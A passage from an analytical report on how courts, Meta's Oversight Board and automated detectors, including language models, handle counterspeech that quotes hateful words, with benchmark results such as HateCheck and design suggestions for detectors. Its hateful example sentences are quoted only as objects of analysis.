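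Meta told the Board that reviewers may consider an author's intention when it is "clear on the face of the content", as in a post that states "I denounce the use of" a slur. The Board doubted that reviewers with this guidance could recognise condemnation in a less formulaic style. If an intention counts as clear only when the author uses a set phrase, a poem will fail the test even when its politics are obvious.

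Even a perfect reviewer would probably have misjudged the post, because the second image on its own shows two slurs in a list and no sign that they are part of a protest poem. The Board recommended that reviewers be able to see every image in a carousel, but acknowledged that this could make reviews take longer.

### How courts have drawn the line

Long before platforms did, judges had to decide whether a person who publishes someone else's hatred shares in it. In 1985 the Danish journalist Jens Olaf Jersild interviewed three members of a racist youth group, the Greenjackets, for a television news magazine. He cut hours of conversation to a few minutes, in which the young men called Black people animals and described throwing paint in an immigrant's face. Danish courts convicted the men for some of their statements, and also convicted Jersild of aiding and abetting them and fined him 1,000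 kroner.

In *Jersild v. Denmark* (1994), the European Court of Human Rights held by twelve votes to seven that Jersild's conviction for broadcasting the Greenjackets' racist remarks had violated his freedom of expression. The Greenjackets themselves could still be punished for making them. An important factor was whether the item, taken as a whole, objectively appeared to have the purpose of spreading racist views. The presenter had introduced it as a portrait of people who hate minorities. Jersild had mentioned the group's criminal records and had countered one remark by pointing out that many Black Americans held important jobs. He had not explained that racism is immoral or illegal, but the majority did not think a short item in a serious news programme needed to do so.

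Four of the dissenting judges thought it "absolutely necessary to add at least a clear statement of disapproval". They considered the journalist's interventions cryptic and pointed out that some viewers might have found support for their prejudices in the broadcast. The other three dissenters doubted that viewers would reject racism without a real word of caution. The Oversight Board's minority made much the same argument about the Two Buttons meme 27 years later.

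*Jersild* is only a partial guide for platforms. The judges relied heavily on the role of the press and on a well-informed audience, and they were reviewing a criminal conviction. An ordinary user's clip also has no studio presenter to introduce it. Still, requiring explicit disapproval is a poor fit for neutral reporting. In a group of cases about posts before Turkish elections, the Oversight Board noted that journalists who report on a slur may not state their purpose because they want to remain impartial, and it asked Meta to protect such reporting explicitly.

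Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the BGH (2007), applied a stricter test to images. German law bans the public use of symbols of unconstitutional organisations, including the swastika, with some exceptions. A man who sold clothes, stickers and CDs to punks stocked many items showing broken, crossed-out or discarded swastikas. The regional court in Stuttgart convicted him, reasoning that large-scale use of the symbol was a crime no matter how clearly the design opposed it.

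The federal judges acquitted him. They held that the ban does not cover a design whose opposition to the organisation is obvious and unambiguous at first glance. A swastika with a line through it fails this test if the line is so thin that people at a distance see only the swastika. One CD cover also failed because its front showed Hitler and an intact swastika, and the only hint of opposition was in the lyrics on the back. The seller escaped punishment for the cover because nobody could prove that he had noticed the problem.

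The German judges also limited how much doubt a reader may raise. One design adapted the familiar sign of a figure dropping litter into a bin, replacing the litter with a swastika. Someone had suggested that the figure might be giving a Nazi salute or taking the swastika out of the bin, but the judges refused to let such remote, theoretical readings undermine a clear message. Their approach is a useful check on reviewers told to remove anything unclear, because almost any post has some hateful interpretation. It would not have settled the Two Buttons case, though, because the Board's minority thought the hateful interpretation was realistic.

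The two courts' standards suit different kinds of post. People take in a symbol at a glance, and Germany bans certain symbols to keep them out of public life whatever the user's motives. An interview or a poem makes its point over time, so judging it on first impressions would be a mistake. The Ye video might fail the German test because its condemnation comes only in the second half, but it passes easily when the reviewer considers it as a whole.

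The third legal source concerns when speech is serious enough to be a crime. The Rabat Plan of Action, which the UN Human Rights Council (2013) published after a series of expert workshops, proposes six factors for judging incitement to hatred:

- the social and political context
- the speaker's standing with the audience
- the speaker's intention
- the content and form of the speech
- its extent, including its reach
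- the likelihood of harm, including how imminent it is

According to *One-pager on "incitement to hatred"* (2022), a statement must meet all six conditions of the test to amount to a crime. The condition on intention protects many counterspeakers. Recklessness and negligence are not enough, and neither is the "mere distribution or circulation" of hateful material, because incitement requires someone to advocate hatred against a target to an audience.

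The six factors are more useful to platforms as prompts than as requirements, because platforms forbid a great deal of speech that is far from criminal, and requiring all six would leave up most of what their rules prohibit. Three of the factors (context, speaker, and content and form) help a reviewer identify the author's stance. UNHCR, the UN's refugee agency, has turned the factors into questions, such as whether the speaker offered any balance of arguments. If the stance is still unclear, reach and likelihood of harm help the reviewer decide how cautious to be. The majority in the Two Buttons case considered both, noting that the comment was in English, for an international audience, and did not increase the risk to Armenians.

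### Sarcasm without markers

Suppose a user writes "Right, because Jews are all so greedy." The sentence has no quotation marks or emoji, and its literal meaning is an antisemitic claim. Posted under a photograph of synagogue volunteers handing out free meals, it almost certainly mocks the stereotype. Under a post that makes the accusation seriously, it could be sarcasm or agreement. The answers to the five questions therefore depend on the thread as well as the words.

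When the thread is not enough to judge a post, the Oversight Board's decisions suggest other evidence. In *Wampum belt*, the Board cited an earlier case in which a user had quoted a Nazi official. The meaning of the quotation, the timing and country of the post, and other users' comments showed that the user did not admire the official. Comments are the least reliable of these clues, because followers may treat a sincere antisemite's slurs as jokes or miss a satirist's point.

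The Two Buttons minority wanted to require users to announce their sarcasm, but this has the same weakness as any rule that demands an explicit statement. A better way to reduce errors is to give reviewers time and local advice, as the Oversight Board recommended in 2021. By the time of the Board's *Cartoon showing Taliban oppression against women* (2024), Meta had reported only partly implementing this recommendation.

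### A thin disclaimer over quoted hate

A disclaimer can be too weak for the material it accompanies, like the thin line through the swastika. Someone might upload a ten-minute neo-Nazi speech with the one-word caption "Disgusting." Without the speech, a single harmless word remains, so the only useful question is what stance the uploader takes toward the speech, and one word is poor evidence of that.

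The Oversight Board has held that a user's statement of intent is not always necessary or sufficient for an exception to apply, but should alert a moderator that one may. The case concerned a post that listed Arabic slurs in order to reclaim them. Three moderators had found a violation, although the user wrote that the post did not "condone or encourage" offensive use of the words.

When a post quotes a single hateful sentence, a short condemnation should normally be enough, since people usually answer insults briefly. A post that shares a complete piece of propaganda needs more commentary, because the propaganda can persuade viewers who ignore the caption. A reviewer can check whether the author selected particular passages, answered any of the claims, or named the speaker as someone to oppose. A link to the speaker's channel would suggest support for the speaker, as would other captions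 from the same account that praise similar speeches. The proportion of hate to commentary is a weak guide by itself, because the Greenjackets' remarks made up much of Jersild's broadcast.

An added caption can also turn a rebuttal into an attack. In the German case, a far-right group copied the picture of the figure throwing away a swastika and added a slogan saying that the "National Resistance" found it amusing and would march on. The BGH saw this as a profession of loyalty to the symbol, although it allowed the punk seller to distribute the same picture. A platform therefore cannot safely decide once whether an image is counterspeech and apply that decision to every copy.

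### Rebuttals that attack the first speaker's group

A hostile rebuttal passes the questions about attribution and stance because its author opposes the quoted words, but it fails when the reviewer examines the author's own words. The table shows how invented replies to "Jews are born greedy" differ by target. Its last column applies a hate speech rule like Meta's.

| Reply | Whom it attacks | Result under a hate speech rule |
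|---|---|---|
| "You are a pathetic liar." | The speaker as an individual | Allowed, though a harassment rule may apply |
| "Antisemitism is a sickness." | An idea | Allowed |
| "Antisemites are vermin." | People who hold a view | Allowed, because a hateful opinion is not a protected characteristic |
| "Somebody should break your legs." | The speaker, with a threat | Not hate speech, but a rule on violence probably forbids it |
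| "What do you expect from a Dane? They're all vermin." | A nationality | Forbidden |
| "You Danes never learn." | Perhaps a nationality, perhaps the people in the thread | Doubtful, and mild enough to leave up |

Provocation may make the reply calling Danes vermin easier to forgive, but the reply still attacks millions of people who never made the accusation. An exception that covered it would also be easy to exploit, because a user who wanted to insult a nationality would only have to find one offensive post by one of its members.

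One reasonable objection to this symmetry is that an insult to a secure majority usually does less damage than the same insult to a persecuted minority, and people who have just read an attack on their own group do not always choose their words carefully. A platform can account for this by responding less severely. For example, it could ask the author to delete only the sentence about Danes, which would preserve the rebuttal and protect the bystanders.

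The Oversight Board upheld the removal of a post in a related case, though the post expressed a historical grievance and was not a reply to hate. Its author protested against the destruction of Armenian heritage in Baku and used a dehumanising slur for Azerbaijanis. The majority found removal proportionate because of the risks to people's safety during an armed conflict, while a minority thought Facebook should have considered measures short of removal. There is less disagreement about violence. The UN Human Rights Council's text of the Rabat Plan rules it out altogether as a response to incitement to hatred.

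### Does mentioning a slur still do harm?

An exception for repeated words is based on the assumption that mentioning a slur does less harm than using it. Philosophers disagree about whether quoting a slur makes it harmless because they disagree about what makes slurs offensive.

Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore argued that slurs offend because they are prohibited words. This view, called prohibitionism, easily explains why people object to a slur inside quotation marks, since a person quoting the word still says or writes it. Under prohibitionism, the speaker's attitude makes no difference, so a counterspeaker who repeats a slur in full breaks the prohibition just as a racist does.

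*Slurs under quotation* presents the reply of critics who locate the offence in the word's meaning. They argue that quotation normally stops a slur from derogating its target, but the derogatory content can still affect the people who hear it. The paper adds that slurs not only offend but also create and reinforce negative attitudes towards a group. This is hard to explain under prohibitionism, since breaking a taboo does not in itself teach anyone to despise a group.

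Beaver and Stanley (2022) see more danger in mentions. In *Raising Hell*, they argue that merely mentioning a slur can assault a listener and help perpetuate a group's marginalisation. They call slurs "hyper-projective", meaning that some of their effects survive even quotation, which blocks most other kinds of implied meaning. *No Harm, Still Foul* examines what is wrong with slurring apart from its effects, and offers moral guidance for teachers and others who discuss slurs.

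Lepore has since changed position, and in *Inflammatory Language* rejects both the view that a slur's sting lies in its meaning and the view that it lies in the taboo. Lepore also denies that every occurrence of a slur triggers the negative associations. Lepore and Una Stojnić later developed a version of this theory that concerns how a slur is articulated. In *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs*, Antony (2025) replies that an articulation gives offence because people recognise it as a particular word.

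Moderators don't have to settle the dispute, because a platform's rule forbids attacks, and someone who quotes a slur to condemn it has not attacked anyone, even if the quotation hurts some readers. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), reviewing linguistic work, notes that it seems more acceptable for people outside the targeted group to quote or discuss a slur than to use it. But if Beaver and Stanley are right, leaving the post unchanged still harms members of the group that the counterspeaker wants to defend.

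### Masking the word instead of removing the post

A platform could reduce that harm by hiding the slur and keeping the rebuttal. It might replace some letters with asterisks, blur the word until a reader taps on it, or ask the author to edit the post. Readers could still follow the argument.

The philosophical theories differ on how well masking a slur would work. If slurs hurt because people prohibit them, an accepted substitute such as "the n-word" should remove most of the offence. If only some occurrences trigger the harmful associations, as Lepore now thinks, changing the word's appearance might be enough. Antony's account gives less reason to expect masking to work, because a reader who recognises the word behind the asterisks may still be hurt by it. Testing these predictions would require an experiment in which members of the targeted groups read masked and unmasked versions of the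 same rebuttal.

The Oversight Board came close to recommending something similar in the Argentine case. It observed that removing one image from a carousel restricts speech less than removing all of them, but can distort the author's meaning, especially if viewers cannot tell that anything is missing. It suggested notifying authors and letting them amend or delete the whole post. A visible mask has an advantage over a missing image because readers know the platform has hidden something.

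Masking suits only some rebuttals. "Jews are born greedy" contains no slur, so a platform would have to hide the entire claim, and the reply would stop making sense. A masked hashtag would have been useless to the user who answered #KillAllMuslims. In a comment to the Board, two civil society groups said that masking two words in the Argentine poem would treat them as shameful, though many LGBTQIA+ activists use them with pride.

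Masking a slur also cannot replace judging the author's stance. A racist insult is still racist with asterisks in the middle, and hateful users already disguise slurs to get past detectors. A reviewer should offer masking only after deciding that the author is quoting, reporting or opposing the slur.

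## Why automated detectors flag rebuttals

Software usually makes the first decision about a post. Platforms mainly rely on three kinds of software: word lists, detectors trained on labelled examples, and language models that follow written instructions. Many systems combine them. All three can flag a rebuttal that repeats the words it opposes, but they do so for different reasons, and they miss different kinds of hate speech.

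### Word lists

Staff compile a list of words that the platform treats as slurs, and software searches new posts for them. When it finds one, it either removes the post or sends it to a reviewer. The software doesn't examine the rest of the sentence, so "You are a [slur]" and "Don't call her a [slur]" get the same result.

The Oversight Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* describes one such removal. Before the African Union elected its chairperson in February 2025, a Facebook user posted about Rigathi Gachagua, Kenya's former deputy president, who had endorsed a candidate from another ethnic group. A second user commented that Gachagua's statement was meant for "tugeges", referring to his supporters. Meta's software matched the word to the company's slur list for Swahili markets, removed the comment and added a strike to the commenter's account. The commenter appealed,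 and a human moderator upheld the removal.

Meta had listed the word as a slur in January 2024, after it spread during the 2022 election, and defined it as "retarded Kikuyu". The Kikuyu are Kenya's largest ethnic group, and Gachagua belongs to it. By 2025 many Kenyans were using the word for anyone who votes out of blind loyalty, whatever their ethnicity. When the Board asked about the listing, Meta investigated, took the word off the list and restored the comment, five months after the user had posted it. The Board concluded that the word did not meet Meta's definition of a slur.

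The comment in the Kenyan case mocked voters and did not answer any hate, so it was not counterspeech. But a user who wrote "Stop calling Kikuyu people tugeges" would have included the same listed word. Meta's policy allows people to repeat a slur to condemn it, but software that only searches for the word cannot apply that exception, so the user would have had to appeal. The moderator in the Kenyan case didn't correct the mistake because the list was part of the rules, though a moderator should at least be able to recognise a condemnation.

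Meta had a reason to act quickly in Kenya, where violence after a disputed election in 2008 killed 1,200 people. The company plans to keep automated removal running there until the 2027 elections. The Board accepted Meta's reasoning but warned that automated enforcement can be too broad, particularly around elections.

Word lists also miss hate speech that contains no listed word. A search for slurs would flag neither "Jews are born greedy" nor the rebuttal that quotes it.

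### Trained detectors

A trained detector learns from posts that people have labelled as hateful or harmless. It adjusts a set of numbers until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. In the simplest version, each word has a weight, and the detector adds up the weights of the words in a post and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

Invented weights show how the detector imagined earlier could give "Jews are born greedy" a score of 0.92 and a rebuttal 0.85. Suppose every post starts at −1.6, and training has given "Jews" a weight of 1.3, "born" 0.3 and "greedy" 2.4. The hateful post totals 2.4, which the usual formula, 1/(1 + e^(−total)), turns into 0.92. The rebuttal, "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes", contains the same words plus "charge" (−0.2), "medieval" (−0.1) and "stereotypes" (−0.4), so its total is 1.7 and its score 0.85.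 The phrase "the charge that" signals that the writer is reporting the claim, not making it, but a detector that only adds up word weights cannot represent this.

More advanced detectors, such as those built on Google's language model BERT, process words in relation to one another and could in principle learn that "the charge that" introduces someone else's claim, but their training data often does little to teach them this. Researchers usually collect posts by searching for words that tend to accompany hate, as Gligorić and colleagues explain, and the resulting datasets include quotations that annotators labelled as harmful. Names of groups cause a similar problem. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) found that 85% of the sentences containing neutral names for marginalised groups in the HateXplain dataset had a hate label. A detector trained on such data can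 get most answers right by treating the word "gay" or "Muslim" as a sign of hate.

The same researchers used more than five million queries to audit five commercial moderation services in 2024: those of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and Perspective, which is run by the Google affiliate Jigsaw. In one experiment they changed only the group named in a sentence, for example from a dominant group to a marginalised one. Using "gay" raised scores by 0.24 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the broader label "LGBTQ+" raised them by 0.05. In another experiment, Google's service labelled 385 of 400 sentences about Jews as toxic, although only half were.

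Two of the researchers sorted a sample of 928 harmless sentences that the services had flagged. Counterspeech made up 6% to 9% of each service's errors, and plain descriptive statements made up 9% to 35%. These shares depend on how many rebuttals the datasets contained, so they don't show how often a service flags rebuttals. But they do suggest that a platform that fixes only its treatment of quotations will still remove many harmless posts about minorities.

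The audit also found that detectors missed a great deal of hate, especially implicit hate. On ToxiGen, a set of mostly machine-generated sentences designed to contain few obvious slurs, Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless sentences but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. Words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" lowered the scores of hateful sentences. A detector's reliance on vocabulary can therefore cause it to miss pleasantly worded attacks as well as flag rebuttals that contain unpleasant words.

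### Language models

A language model receives the post with instructions, such as a definition of hate speech and a list of exceptions, and writes its answer as text, which was a single letter, A or B, in the tests by Gligorić and colleagues. A platform can change the rule by rewriting the instructions, without collecting new examples. The model has also been trained on an enormous amount of ordinary writing, so it can often recognize that "the charge that" introduces someone else's claim.

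A model may still wrongly flag a rebuttal because its instructions don't say how to treat quoted text, or because it gives certain terms heavy weight regardless of context. Gligorić and colleagues found that GPT models tended to flag rebuttals of vaccine misinformation that contained terms such as "mRNA" and "gene therapy". They suspected this was partly because safety training discourages the models from producing health misinformation. The same models made fewer mistakes when the rebuttal used strong words such as "fake" or "lies".

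If strong words of disapproval make a detector more lenient, as that last finding suggests, hateful users could add such words to attacks they endorse.

### The HateCheck tests

Researchers normally test a detector on posts held back from the dataset that trained it. A detector that relies on shortcuts can do well on such a test, because the same shortcuts work on the held-back posts. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) instead tests separate skills, including recognising a rebuttal.

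Researchers interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American charities and campaign groups that deal with online hate. Several complained that systems flagged people for quoting someone to call them out. From the interviews and earlier research, the team listed 59 detection skills and kept the 29 they could test with short, unambiguous English sentences. Eighteen of the tests use hateful sentences, and the other eleven use harmless ones that resemble them, such as "I love immigrants" as a counterpart to "I hate immigrants".

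The team wrote most of the cases from templates, inserting the names of seven groups, including Muslims, women and disabled people. Five trained annotators labelled each case, and agreement among them was 0.93 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. After the team dropped sentences that caused disagreement and others from the same templates, 3,728 cases remained. Two of the tests cover counterspeech. One has 173 denouncements that quote hate, such as "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful." The other has 141 that refer to hate without quoting it, such as "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting."

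The table shows how often four detectors gave the right answer in the winter of 2020–21. The researchers trained two of them, both versions of BERT, on collections of labelled tweets. The other two were commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja.

| Detector | Hateful cases (2,563) | Rebuttals that quote hate (173) | Rebuttals that refer to hate (141) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on about 25,000 tweets | 75.5% | 26.6% | 29.1% |
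| BERT, trained on about 100,000 tweets | 65.5% | 32.9% | 29.8% |
| Perspective | 89.5% | 15.6% | 18.4% |
| SiftNinja | 9.0% | 79.8% | 79.4% |

Perspective was the best at finding hate but the worst on rebuttals, wrongly flagging 261 of the 314. SiftNinja flagged only about 20% of the rebuttals because it labelled nearly everything harmless, and it flagged an even smaller share of the hate, 9%. It caught half of the hateful cases that contained a slur and few of the others, so it probably worked much like a word list.

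Perspective could sometimes distinguish a harmless use of a word from a hateful one. It correctly passed 98% of sentences with harmless swearing, such as "I wish someone could get me the f*ck out of here", but only 3.8% of sentences that negate hate, such as "No [group] deserves to die." Röttger and colleagues suspected that gaps in the training data caused the errors, because their two BERT detectors had the same design but made different mistakes. They could not rule out a limit in the design itself.

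HateCheck is more reliable for finding a detector's weaknesses than for confirming its strengths. Its cases average about nine words, omit the post they answer, and exclude humour because the interviewees disagreed about which jokes are hateful. A detector that passes may still fail on a sarcastic reply full of typing errors. Each template also produced seven or eight cases on average, so the 173 quoting rebuttals probably come from a few dozen distinct sentences at most. Still, Perspective did so poorly on rebuttals that different sentences would be unlikely to reverse the conclusion.

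*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten languages, including Arabic and Mandarin. It kept both counterspeech tests but dropped those for reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalent in most of those languages.

### GPT-4 and expert-written rebuttals

The HateCheck researchers wrote their own rebuttals, whereas Gligorić and colleagues took theirs from two existing collections of expert replies to hateful statements. Two annotators checked a sample of 160 statements, half about misinformation, and confirmed that the originals used the harmful phrases and the replies only mentioned them. The team then asked several models whether each text used or mentioned hateful language and, separately, whether it was hate speech.

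GPT-4 mistook 20% (± 8.57) of the rebuttals for uses of hateful language, but wrongly labelled only 8.89% of them as hate speech. The table compares GPT-4 with other tools on the hate speech question.

| Tool | Rebuttals wrongly labelled hate | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 25.56% ± 8.62 | 13.33% ± 7.51 |
| HateBERT, trained on ToxiGen | 24.44% ± 10.0 | 77.78% ± 7.22 |
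| Perspective, "identity attack" score | 21.11% ± 7.51 | 33.33% ± 9.74 |
| Perspective, "toxicity" score | 20.00% ± 7.51 | 36.67% ± 9.18 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 11.11% ± 6.14 | 22.22% ± 8.07 |
| GPT-4 | 8.89% ± 5.00 | 20.00% ± 7.51 |
| Perspective, "insult" score | 4.44% ± 3.89 | 61.11% ± 9.85 |

These percentages fit a sample of about 90 rebuttals and 90 hateful statements, since 8.89% is 8 out of 90, so the margins of error are wide. GPT-4 probably did better than Perspective's identity attack score, because their ranges barely overlap, but it misclassified only two fewer rebuttals than GPT-3.5-turbo. Perspective's insult score has the lowest error rate on rebuttals but misses most of the hateful statements, so the first column alone is a poor basis for choosing a tool.

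Gligorić and colleagues argue that models flag rebuttals because they fail to distinguish using a statement from mentioning it. For GPT-4, their evidence is strong on misinformation but weak on hate speech. GPT-4 flagged 16.03% of the misinformation rebuttals it had mistaken for uses and 4.2% of those it had recognised as mentions. For hate speech rebuttals, the figures were 12.5% and 6.9%, a gap that could easily be chance. The older GPT-3.5 Instruct showed a much clearer link on hate speech, flagging 53.12% of the rebuttals it had mistaken for uses and 10.34% of those it had recognised as mentions. Explaining the distinction in the instructions also reduced the errors, which supports the argument.

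Error rates varied greatly with the group under discussion. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12.15% of rebuttals about Jewish people, 4.83% of those about Muslims, 2.22% of those about LGBT+ people and 0.76% of those about migrants. These figures seem to come from a larger set of rebuttals, because a rate of 12.15% requires at least 107. The gap between the rates for Jewish people and migrants is too big to be due to chance. The rate for people of colour, 9.09%, is less certain, since it could be a single error among 11 posts.

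The low rate for migrants is less reassuring given how much hate against them the models missed. GPT-3.5-turbo, whose error rates followed a similar pattern, caught 98.11% of hateful statements about Jewish people but only 53.64% of those about migrants. It seems to have applied something like a lower threshold to posts about Jews, so it caught more of the hate against them but also flagged more of the replies defending them. Disabled people were an exception. The model caught 96% of hateful statements about them and wrongly flagged only 4% of rebuttals, so a model can catch most hate without flagging many rebuttals.

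GPT-4 wrongly flagged 28.57% of rebuttals with quotation marks and 7.23% of those without, even though quotation marks conventionally show that a writer is mentioning words rather than using them. But the percentages imply that only seven rebuttals had quotation marks, and that GPT-4 got two of them wrong. A difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, and the statistical test behind that estimate is unreliable with so few cases. Rebuttals of misinformation showed the same pattern, with rates of 25% and 9.84%. One possible explanation is that people use exact quotations for the most severe language.

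The rebuttals of hate speech all came from experts, so error rates could well be higher for ordinary users' replies, which are often ruder and rely more on the thread for their meaning. The researchers also did not measure how human moderators would label the rebuttals.

### Newer language models

Later language models have judged the same text differently. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems: dedicated moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral; the general-purpose models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3; and Perspective. Across 125 groups, the systems differed systematically in the boundary they set between harmful and harmless.

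Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg School tested moderation systems on sentences such as "All [slur] are great people." According to the school, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated slurs as harmful even in positive sentences, while other systems gave more weight to the overall sentiment. Flagging the example sentence isn't clearly wrong, since its writer is using the slur and not quoting it. But a system that flags any slur will probably also flag a rebuttal that quotes one. Two platforms with identical written rules could therefore treat the same rebuttal differently because they use different software.

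*Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (Patel, Mehta and Blackburn, 2025) tested eight openly available models on 11,315 tweets, giving them the same written definition of antisemitism that people had used to label the tweets. The models wrongly flagged quoted text, news-style reports, posts that merely contained offensive or stereotypical terms, and a misspelling of "likes" that happened to form a slur. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.66 on a measure that counts both missed antisemitism and false alarms, where 1 is perfect.

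*Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested whether models follow the rule they are given. One rule forbade offensive wording but excluded mild, joking or quoted words unless they were severe or dominated the comment. Another forbade hostile intent and excluded quotation, criticism and reporting. On comments from a public dataset, GPT-5.2 caught 94% of those that broke the first rule but classified only 63% of all comments correctly, mainly because it flagged harmless ones. Under the second rule it caught only 33% of violations. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the same pattern, catching 91% of violations under the first rule and 25% under the second.

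These results suggest that telling a model to judge intent instead of wording, as a platform might do to protect rebuttals, could reduce false alarms but leave up many hostile posts that avoid obvious slurs. The exact figures should be treated with caution because the tests covered harmful content in general, not just hate speech, and Zhang and colleagues used scores from another model, GPT-4.1, to determine the correct answers. When five people checked 200 examples, their majority view matched those answers 82% of the time for wording and 84% for intent, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the answers.

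Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, tested rebuttals more directly, in a mixture of Hindi and English common on Indian social media. They wrote 72 pairs of sentences containing the same slur, with one sentence using it against a woman and the other condemning or mentioning it. They trained several simple detectors and tested them on kinds of sentences that were not in the training data. The best detector overall wrongly flagged 32% of the condemnations and caught 75% of the abusive uses.

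When the researchers trained and tested detectors on the 72 pairs alone, the best one passed all 72 condemnations but missed 14 of the 72 abusive sentences. Its accuracy was 93%, but it classified both sentences correctly in only 82% of the pairs. The researchers argue that scoring by pairs is better because a detector that flags both sentences, or neither, scores 50% under ordinary accuracy without distinguishing them.

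A frontier language model labelled every sentence in the set correctly, but it had also helped write the test, so the researchers treat its perfect score as an optimistic upper limit. Writing a fair test is also hard. In one pair, the test labels the Hindi for "She was called [slur]" as misogynistic, though a woman's friend might say the same thing to report abuse. The researchers marked two such sentence patterns as borderline.

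These results show that language models can recognise short, explicit rebuttals, but not how reliably current models recognise the messier ones that users write. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are no longer their companies' latest models, and the 2026 test of them did not report separate results for counterspeech.

### Are the rebuttals themselves hostile?

Detectors might flag many rebuttals because the rebuttals are abusive. People who answer racists are often angry, and if their replies contain attacks of their own, a high score is not a mistake.

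*Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* provides the best evidence for this. It examined replies to newcomers in 104 hate communities on Reddit, using a language model to identify counterspeech and Perspective to measure its toxicity. Counterspeech was less toxic than hate speech, but on average 88% more toxic than other replies in the same communities and 330% more toxic than replies in ordinary communities. Removing quotations and common slurs hardly changed the scores.

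That check rules out only the simplest version of the claim that detectors react just to borrowed words, because counterspeakers often repeat hateful words without formally quoting them. A reply such as "So Jews are born greedy now? Idiot" contains no quoted passage to delete and no slur to replace. The word "Jews" would also stay in the text, and the audit of commercial services found that neutral group names can raise a score. Perspective is one of the tools that misclassify rebuttals, so its scores can't show whether the replies were hostile.

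The model also mislabelled some replies as counterspeech. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, 81% of its counterspeech labels were correct. Hateful replies among the other 19% could have raised the average. People who reply in hate communities may also be more combative than those who answer a relative's post on Facebook.

Detectors mistake even civil rebuttals for hate, so hostility can't fully explain their mistakes. HateCheck's denouncements call a statement "deeply hurtful", and detectors still flagged most of them. The experts in the GPT-4 tests wrote their replies to persuade, and some tools flagged more than a fifth of them. Real rebuttals are also often rude, which probably adds to the number flagged.

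A reply can be correctly scored as toxic without breaking a hate speech rule. Perspective defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. "You are a pathetic liar" fits that definition but doesn't attack a protected group. A platform that treats toxicity scores as hate speech scores will therefore remove angry replies that its hate speech rule allows. To find out how many flagged replies break the rule, it would need reviewers to judge them alongside the original posts.

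## Building a detector that separates rebuttal from hate

To make a detector flag fewer rebuttals, a builder can change its training examples, the context it receives with each post, or its instructions. Any of these changes can also let more hate through, so the builder has to test for both errors after each change.

### Labelling counterspeech as its own class

Many training sets use only two labels, hateful and harmless. A rebuttal that quotes hate then gets the same label as any other harmless post, and if the data contains few rebuttals, a detector can misclassify nearly all of them and still have high overall accuracy. Adding a third label for counterspeech trains the detector to distinguish rebuttals from the attacks they answer, and lets the builder count how often it confuses the two.

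Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, built a detector that separates counterspeech from hate speech. Social scientists listed adjectives that describe the two. A language model estimated how well each adjective fitted a post, and a small classifier used those estimates to label the post. Across five datasets, the detector averaged 0.69 out of 1 on a measure that counts misses and false alarms for each label and gives rare labels the same weight as common ones. The average doesn't show how many rebuttals the detector called hate, which is what a platform most needs to know. But a builder can see which adjectives decided a case, and so notice if the detector is treating anger as hatred.

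A single three-way choice doesn't work for hostile rebuttals. "What do you expect from a Dane? They're all vermin" answers an antisemite and also breaks the rules, so an annotator who can pick only one label will be wrong either way. Such replies won't be rare. *Dialogues of Dissent* sorts counterspeech by whether it addresses the hateful author, the targeted group or the content of the message, and the first category includes replies that refer to the author's own social group. It would be better to ask annotators separately whether the post opposes hate and whether its own words attack a protected group.

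A detector trained only on experts' replies may learn to associate rebuttal with a calm tone and correct spelling, and continue to flag rude rebuttals as hate.

### Supplying the parent post, caption and thread

The quality of labels depends on the information annotators have. In *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022) had annotators label comments with and without seeing the comment above. Seeing it changed labels from hate to counterspeech in 8.4% of cases and from counterspeech to hate in 18.7%.

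The second figure is more surprising. Context exposed hate more often than it cleared rebuttals, though clearing rebuttals is the usual reason for recommending context. In an invented example, "Disgusting, someone should report this" looks like a rebuttal until the reader learns that it replies to a photograph of two men getting married. A platform that judges replies in isolation is therefore probably missing hate as well as removing counterspeech.

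Yu and colleagues also found that swearing in the parent comment suggested that the reply was counterspeech, while swearing in the reply suggested hate. A detector that sees both comments might wrongly learn to label any polite reply to a rude comment as counterspeech, and any angry reply to a polite racist as hate.

The input has to show which words the detector is judging and which are background. If the builder simply joins the reply to its parent, a detector that adds up word weights will count the parent's words towards the reply's score, so "That's a medieval myth" would score as badly as the accusation it answers. For images and video, the input should include the caption, every picture in the post and a full transcript, since the Oversight Board's cases about the Argentine poem and the Ye interview both depended on material outside the offending part.

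Annotators and detectors should also have the same information. The annotators who labelled the tweets used by Patel and colleagues could look at images, links and replies, but the language models received only the text. For some of the cases they missed, the models' explanations cited a lack of context, and the researchers agreed that the text wasn't enough to justify the label. A detector trained on such data would have to predict some labels that depend on information it doesn't have.

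### Learning from reversed removals

When an appeal succeeds, the platform gets a post that its system misjudged, along with the correct label. These posts come from real users, so they include the slang and sarcasm missing from expert collections.

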